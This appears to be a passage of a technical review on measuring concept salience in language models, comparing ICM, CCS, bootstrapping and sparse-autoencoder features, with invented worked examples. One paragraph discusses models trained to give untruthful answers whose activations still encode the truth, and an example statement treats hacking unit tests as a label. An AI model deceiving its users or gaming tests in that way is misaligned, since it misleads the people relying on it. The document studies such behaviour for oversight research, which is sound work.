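Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements about harmlessness. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another says the reverse. A third says that hacking unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth says the reverse. The table gives scores for two consistent labellings and one contradictory one. The probabilities are invented, the logarithms are natural, and α is 50. The sum in I(D) runs over ordered pairs, so each contradiction counts twice.

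| Lying better | Honesty better | Hacking better | Correct code better | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | True | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | −0.66 | 0 | −33 |
| False | True | True | False | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | −4.24 | 0 | −212 |
| True | True | True | True | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The first labelling scores higher than the second because a single concept explains all four labels. But calling everything "True" scores higher than both, because a label that never changes is the easiest to predict and the penalty for contradictions is small next to α. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

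Trying every labelling is impossible for more than a few dozen items. ICM instead builds the labelled set step by step, using a version of simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad moves early on and fewer later:

1. Label 8 random examples at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that are logically related to labelled ones get priority.
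3. Give it whichever label the model finds more probable after reading the rest of the labelled set.
4. For any contradiction this creates, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the score rises by Δ > 0. If Δ is negative, keep it with probability exp(Δ/T).
6. Lower the temperature T slightly and return to step 2.

T starts at 10 and, by the paper's formula, falls to about 1.3 by the thousandth step. The chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 10 therefore falls from 37% to less than 0.1%. Because log-probabilities are negative, every new label lowers the score unless it makes the existing labels easier to predict. A new label with a probability of 0.8 lowers the score by 11 points when α is 50 but by only 4.5 when α is 20, which is presumably why Wen and colleagues reduced α to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many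 labels.

Starting the search with 8 labels is a compromise. With none, the model has no examples of the task and guesses almost at random. When the search started with labels on every example, it often got stuck near them. Even when all 8 labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell only moderately, because later steps can correct earlier labels.

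CCS doesn't determine which side of its probe represents the concept, but ICM avoids this problem. Reversing all four labels in the first row would leave them consistent with one another, but "True" and "harmless" already have meanings for the model, so Wen and colleagues expect it to assign the reversed labels a lower probability.

### ICM's results

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 base models, using the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. In GSM8K, the task was to judge whether a proposed solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. The author-gender task used the pairs of blog posts described earlier. In Alpaca, the task was to pick the more helpful and harmless of two replies to a user. The table gives percentage accuracy on test items. The second-to-last column shows the model's accuracy with ICM's labels, and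 the last column shows its accuracy with labels from outside.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Author gender | about 65 | not tested | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct labels) |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human labels) |

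On the first three datasets, ICM came within about one point of correct labels. It beat the human labels on Alpaca, but each of those came from a single annotator, while the test labels were the majority vote of four. Some of ICM's advantage there may come from avoiding the quirks of individual annotators.

To test whether the models were merely robust to bad labels, Wen and colleagues made labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. Few-shot prompts with these labels did substantially worse than prompts with ICM's. This seems to clash with the weak-to-strong experiments, where random errors did less damage than predictable ones. A likely explanation is that ICM's errors come from the model itself, so the model loses little accuracy by learning from mistakes it would have made anyway. A student that learns a weaker supervisor's predictable errors loses accuracy because it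 picks up mistakes it would not otherwise have made.

Without the consistency check, results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended up giving every item the same label.

ICM did no better than chance on the sun poems described earlier, but the prompt asked which poem was better, and a model that sorted the pairs perfectly by literary quality would also have scored 50%. The result therefore shows only that, under this prompt, the "sun" concept was no more salient than whatever the model took "better" to mean. Its salience could differ if the prompt asked for poems about nature or didn't mention quality.

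### Simpler methods do nearly as well

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested which parts of ICM are responsible for its results. Their simplest baseline, a few-shot prompt with random labels, recovered 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of a long prompt full of correct labels, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within a point of few-shot prompts with correct labels, so ICM had little room to improve on it.

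Random labels were not enough on GSM8K, where accuracy levelled off at about 61%, compared with 68% for correct labels. Bootstrapping helped close this gap. The model first labels some examples zero-shot, then uses them in 8-example prompts to label a fresh batch. The new labels go into a longer prompt for the test items. With a consistency check between rounds, bootstrapping closed 83–100% of the gap in prompting and 91–99% of the corresponding gap in fine-tuning. Using only the model's most confident predictions in each round made little further difference.

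Most of ICM's success therefore seems to come from showing the model the task, feeding the model's own predictions back to it and removing contradictions. The annealed search for mutually predictable labels may add little. But bootstrapping also chooses labels that the model predicts from other labels, so it may increase mutual predictability without computing it. The comparison also isn't controlled, because Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM and used its published scores instead. In their attempt on Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. They had confirmed with Wen and colleagues that their settings were the same, and other researchers told them of similar problems.

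Cost is another reason to prefer the simple methods. Each step of ICM has to rescore the labelled set, so the total work grows with the square of the number of labels. Labelling 256 items with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end graphics processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. (Wen and colleagues used a more scalable variant of ICM when they trained an assistant with it.)

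Shrivastava and colleagues also found two flaws that affect how well the original results measure salience. One was that the prompts ended with a space. Llama models usually attach a space to the start of the next word, so after a separate space they tend to predict a number. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and accuracy with random labels more. The original zero-shot scores therefore made the concepts look somewhat harder to reach than they are.

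The other flaw is specific to TruthfulQA. The consistency check there required answers with the same correct label to receive the same label, which reveals part of the solution. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome and Moscow. All three are wrong, so the check forces them to share a label. If the model labels one correctly, the other two must be correct as well. ICM's 90.9% on truthfulness may therefore be inflated, which would affect any comparison between truthfulness and mathematical correctness.

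All of these results used training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by roughly 10 points, while the label-free baselines mostly either didn't improve or fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the extra correct labels teach the model something new. So a concept can look fully recovered at one dataset size only because supervised performance at that size was low.

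### Which labelling is most coherent?

The theoretical paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates these methods to description length. It treats the pretrained model as a prior and equates the coherence of a set of answers with how briefly they can be described under that prior. Online codelength measures how many bits a given set of labels takes, and label-free methods in effect search for the labels that take the fewest.

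The labels that take the fewest bits to describe may not belong to the concept with the highest prior. Suppose a model's prior is 1,000 times higher for truth than for political leaning, but it classifies statements by leaning with 95% confidence and by truth with only 75% (all invented numbers). Describing 100 labels that match the model's judgments takes about 7 bits for leaning and 42 for truth. The lower prior adds about 10 bits for leaning, which still leaves its total about 24 bits below truth's. With fewer than about 30 labels, truth would have the lower total. Mutual predictability gives the prior even less weight, because the model predicts each label from the other 99, which already identify the concept. The prior can still affect ICM's first steps, when there are few labels.

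A label-free method can return a concept because the model assigns it a higher prior or because the model can apply it more confidently. Running the method on datasets of different sizes would help to distinguish these explanations. If the method returns one concept on small datasets and another on large ones, that would suggest that the first has the higher prior and the second is easier for the model to apply.

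### Finding the wrong feature

Burns, Ye and colleagues expected few features besides truth to satisfy the consistency requirement of CCS. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it. For example, let h be 1 for questions that start with a vowel and 0 for the rest. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. This probe answers "yes" to every question that starts with a vowel. They also prove, using a slightly corrected loss, that for any probe and any way of sorting the questions into "yes" and "no", there is a probe with the same loss that sorts them that way.

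The proofs don't show that a linear probe can represent such a feature, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this using film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With ordinary prompts, CCS, PCA and a clustering method all distinguished positive reviews from negative ones well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. All three methods' accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and clustering sorted the prompts by the added word. The CCS results depended on the probe's random starting weights, and a substantial number of its 50 runs sorted by the added word with 100% accuracy.

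In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice. All the methods then predicted what Alice thought of the film instead of whether the review was positive. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only when Alice stated her view several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking her beliefs.

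Another experiment left the opinion implicit. The examples in the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic, always correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies, while PCA and clustering mostly predicted the correct ones. The methods' results also changed with prompt wording that shouldn't affect the model's knowledge. On TruthfulQA, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally raised accuracy, especially for PCA and clustering.

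CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would. This suggests that CCS's results come mostly from the contrast pairs and little from its consistency requirement. Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate requirements to have the same problem, because representing what different groups of people believe is useful to a model trained on internet text, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

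*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) reports a more favourable result for models trained to give untruthful answers in some contexts. Probes trained on middle-layer activations from the truthful contexts still found the truth in the untruthful ones, even when the probes were unsupervised. A model's activations can therefore still encode the truth when its output is false. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the difference from Farquhar and colleagues' findings, since they also probed near the middle of the model, at layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla. Their distractions were in the text itself, where a probe can pick them up directly.

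### Contests between two concepts

Canavan and colleagues extended these tests to few-shot prompting and to probes trained on an easier task with correct labels. They used bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM because it takes less compute. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem. The researchers gave one solution, chosen at random, an irrelevant distinguishing feature. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with that solution's answer, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and writing the solution in the past or future tense changed it by less than 2.

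They also used texts with two natural concepts. On the political statements described earlier, the methods usually followed leaning more closely than correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness. The only exceptions were combinations of many PCA directions. On comments from news sites, most methods followed toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception.

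These experiments were safety tests, but the same design can measure relative salience. The experimenter collects texts with two labels, say truth and leaning, and balances them so that each of the four label combinations covers a quarter of the texts. A label-free method then sorts the texts into two classes. On half of the texts the two labels conflict, so the assigned class matches only one of them. The share of these texts on which it matches the truth label measures how salient truth is relative to leaning.

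In the other half of the texts, truth and leaning agree. If the method's result matches this shared label only 50% of the time, the method has probably found neither concept, and its score on the conflict items is meaningless. For a CCS or PCA probe, the side that matches the shared label more often should count as "yes". Choosing the side that gives truth the highest score would bias the comparison toward truth, because swapping the sides changes which concept the probe matches on every conflict item.

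Experimenters should test three prompts: one that asks for truth, one that asks for leaning, and one that asks for neither. If the recovered answers match truth on 15% of the conflict items with the neutral prompt and 30% with the truth prompt (invented numbers), asking for truth helps, but most answers still match leaning. Each concept also needs its own supervised ceiling, to check that the model can judge the concept that is recovered less often at all. For CCS, it is worth running many random starts and reporting the share that recovers each concept, because an average accuracy of 75% could mean that every probe is about 75% accurate or that half are perfect and half are at chance.

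Even when a method clearly recovers one concept rather than another, the result shows little about how much more salient that concept is. One way to measure the difference is to weaken the recovered concept. For an artificial rival such as Alice's opinion, the experimenter can vary how many times she repeats it and record when the method switches. For natural concepts, the experimenter can count decisive examples, as with ambiguous prompts, though the method is then no longer label-free.

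### Avoiding a circular argument

Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it was the most salient of the three added features, but their evidence for its salience is the damage it did. Wen and colleagues similarly call the sun concept "not salient" after designing a task to make ICM fail. If a concept counts as salient whenever a label-free method returns it, salience can't explain why the method returned it.

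The order of the three features has another possible explanation. In most training text, a professor's view is evidence about which answer is right, while punctuation and tense are not. Nothing in the model's input showed that the researchers had assigned the professor's support at random. Following the professor may therefore be a reasonable way to look for the truth, rather than a sign that another concept displaced it. The same applies to Alice, since the prompt introduced her as an expert everyone agrees with. A cleaner test would compare her with a character described as usually guessing at random.

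An experimenter can avoid circular reasoning by measuring salience in another way before the contest, for example by counting how many labels a probe needs for each concept, and using the result to predict the winner. Alternatively, the experimenter can define salience as winning such contests, provided they then test whether it predicts something else, such as the effect of weak labels.

Contests among three or more concepts can also test whether salience falls on a single scale. If it does, and leaning beats truth and truth beats tense, then leaning should beat tense. Repeated violations would mean that the outcome depends on the pair or dataset, so the concepts can't be ranked. Canavan and colleagues' experiments can't be combined into such a test because each uses a different set of texts.

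### Rare classes and questions without an answer

CCS is meant for training sets in which both classes are common. If every proposed solution in a training set is wrong, every text ending in "Yes" is false and every text ending in "No" is true. Subtracting each group's average should then remove the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference between the last words. But on GSM8K, Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and PCA did at least as well when trained only on incorrect solutions as when trained on a balanced set, and significantly worse when trained only on correct ones. They call the result for incorrect solutions surprising, and it remains unexplained.

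The problem was clearer in a security task, where the model had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them had an area under the ROC curve above 0.75. A probe trained on simple number comparisons instead of these sequences reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. In a summary post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that performance was already low on the balanced set, partly because of features such as the length of the answer.

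Harmful or dishonest behavior is usually rare in real data, so class imbalance is likely to affect safety traits more than the correctness of mathematical solutions. Researchers measuring salience have the correct labels and can balance the classes. People who use a label-free method because no one can supply labels can't do this, so a method that easily recovers a concept in a balanced experiment may not recover it in practice.

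Some questions also have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, where an ideal method would give the claims intermediate scores. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from differences among the mathematics items:

relative confidence = ½ Var(mathematics scores) / Var(all scores)

with both kinds of item weighted equally. The value is 0.5 if the scores for mathematics and politics have the same distribution, and approaches 1 if the political scores all cluster around the mathematics average. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.8.

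The methods failed in different ways. CCS largely separated mathematics from politics, an obvious difference between the texts that has nothing to do with truth. Bootstrapped prompting ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct. The method feeds the model's predictions back as examples, so a slight initial preference for liberal answers could have grown with each round. High confidence from a label-free method is therefore poor evidence that it has found the intended concept. Adding some unanswerable items to a salience experiment is an easy check, since a method that confidently sorts them must be using some other feature, at least on those items.

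## Measuring prominence among sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands or millions of candidate features at once without using labels. Other label-free methods return only one way of sorting the texts, usually the dominant one. With an SAE, an experimenter can look for the intended concept even when a different one dominates, and measure salience by how prominent the intended concept is among the features.

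Individual neurons are poor measures of a concept's salience because a typical neuron responds in several unrelated contexts. One explanation is that models store more concepts than they have neurons by giving the concepts slightly overlapping directions in activation space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate these directions.

### How an SAE learns its dictionary

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic. An SAE takes the activations x at one layer and rebuilds them as a sum of feature directions:

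x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant vector. The activation of the feature is

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

so each feature has its own small linear detector, with weights eᵢ and a constant cᵢ, and stays at zero unless the detector responds. Training minimizes the average over many tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the sum penalizes feature activity, so the SAE learns to describe each token with few features. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the SAE could avoid the activity penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. TopK SAEs drop this penalty and keep only the k most active features for each token.

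Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Sonnet's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but a concept could lie in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Dead features, which never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, made up 2% of the smallest SAE and 65% of the largest, leaving the largest with about 12 million working features.

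A simplified calculation shows which concepts this loss favors. Suppose a concept occurs on a share q of tokens and shifts the activations there by a distance g, in a direction that no other feature covers. Without its own feature, the concept adds g² to the loss on each of those tokens. With a feature of strength f, it adds (g − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = g − λ/2. The feature therefore lowers the average loss by

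q (g − λ/2)²

provided that g is larger than λ/2. A concept with a smaller shift never earns a feature. If λ is 2 (all numbers invented), a shift of 10 saves 81 per token and a shift of 4 saves 9, so the fainter concept has to occur nine times as often to be worth as much. An SAE with a limited number of features will tend to spend them on common concepts with large shifts, whether or not the model relies on those concepts most.

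### Matching a feature to a concept

Features are identified only by number, so the experimenter has to work out which one corresponds to the concept. One option is to have a language model describe them. The reissued version of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) explains how the researchers did this for hundreds of names. They gave Sonnet a prompt that ended with the name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet then described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether the description specifically picked out the concept. A feature for mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman wouldn't qualify, but one for such physicists and "especially" Feynman barely would. Descriptions are less reliable for abstract concepts. For example, a feature described as "claims in a confident tone" might or might not track falsehood.

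If labelled examples are available, the experimenter can test each feature as a classifier and keep the best one. But with thousands of features and few labels, some will fit by luck. If each of 16,384 features fired at random on half of the texts, about 16 of them would match 10 labels perfectly. With 20 labels, the expected number falls to about 0.016. The labels used to choose the feature should be included in the reported label count, as should the validation labels for a probe.

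A third option is to change a feature's activation and see how the model's output changes. The researchers found a feature that responds to code for adding numbers. They fixed its activation at five times its maximum while Sonnet processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet gave the result as 3 and described the function as returning the sum of its inputs. This is good evidence that the feature carries the concept of addition, though an activation that large is outside the model's normal range.

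### Scores for prominence

Once a concept has a matching feature, an experimenter can measure its prominence in several ways.

| Score | How to compute it | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Check whether any feature passes the matching test | Whether the SAE gave the concept its own feature |
| Smallest dictionary | Train SAEs of increasing size and record the first with a match | How well the concept competes for features |
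| Firing rate | Share of tokens on which the feature is active | How common the concept is, including false alarms |
| Firing strength | Average or maximum activation when the feature is active | How far the concept shifts the activations |
| Share of variance | Variance in the activations that the concept's label predicts, divided by the total | How common the concept is and how large its shift is |
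| k-feature probe | Accuracy or F1 of a linear probe that can use only the best k features | How cleanly and compactly the features separate the concept |
| Effect on output | Change in the model's answers when the feature is turned up or off | Whether the model uses what the feature carries |

The share of variance depends heavily on the test set. If the average activations with and without a concept are a distance g apart, and the concept occurs in a fraction q of the texts, the concept accounts for a variance of q(1 − q)g². In a balanced dataset, this variance is 0.25g². If the concept occurs in 1 text in 100, the variance is about 0.01g², or 25 times less, although the model represents the concept in the same way.

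Two reasonable scores can also rank the same concepts in opposite orders. In a hypothetical example, an experimenter tests a harmful-request feature and a wrong-solution feature on 1,000 texts.

| | Harmful requests | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that contain the concept | 100 | 100 |
| Texts on which the feature fires | 200 | 60 |
| Texts on which it fires correctly | 90 | 57 |
| Average strength when active | 6 | 2 |
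| Average activation over all texts | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Harmful requests are ten times as prominent as wrong solutions by average activation. Wrong solutions are more prominent by F1, because the feature for harmful requests also fires on 110 harmless texts, which might be crime reports or safety instructions. If those activations are weak, counting only strong activations could reverse the F1 ranking.

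*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to calling Sonnet's best-known feature the "Golden Gate Bridge feature", on the grounds that most of the text on which it fires has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues report that its strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges and other monuments. These claims can both be true if weak activations far outnumber strong ones, in which case the firing rate is a poor measure of how prominent the bridge is.

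Averaging over tokens can also hide a concept, as it did for the emotions that Goldberg and colleagues tested. In one of their image sets, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens without it, but most images containing the concept had at least one token above that level. Including more than the top 5–10% of a concept's activations made detection worse. If SAE features behave similarly, the strongest activation in each text is a better score than the average.

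### Common concepts get features first

Whether a concept has a feature in the dictionary is closely tied to how often it appears in the text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* checked which of 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) had features. Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had one, while those that appeared rarely did not. Larger SAEs had features for rarer names, and the frequency needed for a feature was similar in all four categories.

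In each SAE, a name had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of working features. For the largest SAE, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of working features, the curves for the three SAEs roughly coincided. If this pattern holds, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working features.

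Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. They point out that a model can also identify something through a combination of features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Frequency could matter because the concept appeared often in the model's pretraining data, which might make it salient to the model, or because it appeared often in the SAE's training data, which would reflect the SAE rather than the model. The researchers can't separate these explanations, because they trained the SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's pretraining data. It is also unclear how the rule applies to truthfulness or harmfulness. The researchers deliberately chose concepts with unambiguous one-word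 names, and counting false claims in a corpus is much harder than counting mentions of a metal.

A similar pattern appeared in older networks without SAEs. *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (Na, Choe et al., 2019) matched words and phrases to single units of networks for classification and translation. In a classifier of news topics, the number of units per concept, a measure of the concept's prominence, correlated more strongly with the concept's frequency (0.73) than with how much removing it hurt the classifier (0.49).

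### Simple features take up more variance

Even when two concepts are equally common and equally useful, the one that is easier to compute usually accounts for more of the variance in the activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features of a list of binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The networks learned to compute both perfectly on new lists. A follow-up article, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance just before the output, while the hard one explained around 5%.

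Part of the gap arises because networks learn easy features sooner. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance. Hard features also have more possible encodings, which spreads their variance over more directions. Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks computed both correctly.

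Some image networks were exceptions, giving more variance to an object's shape than to its color even though they learned color faster. One common training method combined with dropout also slightly favored the hard feature. Researchers comparing two concepts therefore can't assume the direction of the bias.

Ranking features by their effect on output can give the opposite order from ranking them by variance. The researchers pushed the activations along each feature's direction until the network changed its answer, and the hard feature needed a smaller push. This is expected, because a feature with low variance has a smaller gap between "present" and "absent". Pushing every feature by the same distance therefore makes faint concepts look influential. A fairer test is to move each feature from its typical value when absent to its typical value when present.

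These were small networks trained to output every feature, so the 10-to-1 ratio may not carry over to a pretrained language model. The bias matters less for measuring salience than for explaining a model's computations. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights also favors concepts with a large gap. If fine-tuning is similarly biased, the easy feature is more salient, even though the network uses both equally well.

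### Splitting and absorption

The number of features for a concept changes with the size of the dictionary. In the SAEs for Sonnet, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A larger dictionary can therefore lower the score of each San Francisco feature while covering the city better.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this splitting with a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They used the base model Gemma 2 2B and a public collection of SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. In one of these SAEs, the letter L had separate features for lowercase and uppercase. They detected such splits by training probes on the best k features and looking for jumps in F1 of more than 0.03 as k grew. From one feature to two, F1 rose clearly for L but barely changed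 for N. They don't consider splitting necessarily a problem, since the split features are easy to find. A comparison of concepts can account for splitting by reporting F1 at every k from one to, say, fifteen.

Absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over part of a general concept, is more troublesome. One feature seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it never fired on the word "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar as the first feature's to the "starts with S" direction of an ordinary probe, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues turned off the "short" feature, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they turned off any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component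 from the feature, turning it off no longer had a significant effect.

This happens because the training loss penalizes feature activity. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions at right angles and both have strength 1. Representing the word with two features adds 2λ to the loss. A single feature that points between the two directions adds √2λ, or about 1.41λ, and reconstructs the activations equally well. Chanin and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE stopped firing the general feature whenever the specific one was present.

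Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. A larger dictionary can therefore make a general concept look less prominent. This matters for safety traits, which often have many specific forms. A general deception feature might not activate on phishing emails because a phishing feature has absorbed that part of the concept. A probe on k features recovers only some of the loss, since it would need a separate feature for every common form of deception.

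The sparsity setting also changes the kind of error. SAEs with few active features per token tended to learn letter features that rarely gave false alarms but missed many words, and SAEs with many active features did the reverse. For letter features, about 25 to 50 active features per token worked best in the first half of Gemma's layers, and 50 to 100 in the second half. Comparing concepts at a single setting can therefore favor the concepts that setting suits.

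### Different seeds and different texts

The features that an SAE learns depend on the random weights from which its training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in these starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both the detectors and the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small base model, and 30% of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

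The unshared features had worse automatic descriptions on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Whether an experimenter finds a feature for legal citations can therefore depend on the SAE's random seed.

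It is therefore better to report presence as the share of seeds whose dictionaries contain the concept, but even nine seeds give only a rough estimate. If a concept appears in half of all possible dictionaries, it will usually appear in two to seven of the nine.

Some design choices reduce the problem but don't remove it. SAEs with an activity penalty shared more features between training runs than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of smaller SAEs with an activity penalty had found more than 90% of features shared in GPT-2. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should make consistency between training runs an essential criterion for evaluating SAEs and proposes a score for it.

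Paulo and Belrose conclude more modestly that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but doesn't give a unique list of what the model uses. Salience can still be measured under that view. Two SAEs could divide "harmful request" into different pieces, and a probe on the best ten features could still reach the same F1 in both. Paulo and Belrose compared individual features, so their experiments don't show how much a score for a whole labelled concept would vary between SAEs.

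The dictionary size needed to capture a concept also depends on the SAE's training text. Refusals, for example, are common in conversations with assistants and rare in most other writing. Suppose they occur once in 100 million tokens of web text and once in 10,000 tokens of chat logs (invented numbers). If the frequency rule for names also holds for refusals, an SAE trained on web text would need about 100 million working features to have an even chance of including a refusal feature, while one trained on chat logs would need about 10,000. The required size differs by a factor of 10,000 even though the model's representation of refusal is the same in both cases.

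### SAE features and ordinary probes

If an SAE isolates a concept cleanly, its feature should classify examples about as well as a probe trained on labels. In the first-letter experiments, no SAE matched the probe. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAE, because it is trained to reconstruct activations, while the probe is trained to predict the labels. A large difference still shows that the concept is readable in the activations but doesn't have a clean feature.

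SAE features could have an advantage when labels are scarce, because a probe on one good feature has to fit only a weight and a threshold, while an ordinary probe has to fit thousands of weights. But the same few labels must also be enough to find the right feature, and absorption limits how accurate the single-feature probe can be. The number of labels at which an ordinary probe becomes more accurate than the SAE probe would be a useful score, because it depends on both how easily the concept can be read and how well the dictionary isolates it.

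A more basic objection is that features that reconstruct the activations well may not be units the model computes with. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues raise this objection in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) and propose building concepts into the model during training. Their model, Steerling-8B, passes part of its computation through a fixed library of more than 33,000 concepts, each with its own direction. They report that it scores within roughly 10% of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, and that models trained this way align better with human concepts as they grow.

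Researchers don't have to search such a model for a matching feature, and its labels don't change with an SAE's random seed. But its developers deliberately built those concepts into its computation during training, so their prominence doesn't show what ordinary pretraining would have made salient. Researchers still need to train SAEs on an ordinary base model to learn that.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

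The experimenter should measure both concepts with the same SAEs, with the same design, number of working features, sparsity and length of training, and use the same search to choose the layers for both. Since no single setting suits every concept, the experimenter should repeat the comparison at several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, with several seeds at each. If harmful requests rank above wrong solutions only in large dictionaries, the ranking depends on the SAE.

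A fair comparison between two concepts requires that they be equally broad and that the matching rule be equally strict for both. "Harmful request" covers many more kinds of text than "wrong sign in a subtraction", so it would be subject to far more splitting and absorption. The test sets should have the same class balance and the same number of labels for choosing features.

Frequency needs the most care. The experimenter can use the curve for names to predict how often a concept should have a feature, given its frequency in the SAE's training text, and then check whether it has one more often than predicted. As an invented example, suppose refusal and the best chess move both have a predicted rate of 50%, but refusal has a feature in eight of nine dictionaries and the best chess move in only two. Frequency in the SAE's training text can't explain that difference. The prediction should not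 use frequency in the pretraining text, because frequent exposure during pretraining may be why a concept is salient in the model.

Separating the two frequencies requires a model whose pretraining data are public. Pythia is a good candidate, and Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs for it on its pretraining text. An experimenter could leave the model unchanged and train other SAEs on versions of that text with more or fewer examples of a concept, so any change in the concept's prominence would come from the SAE.

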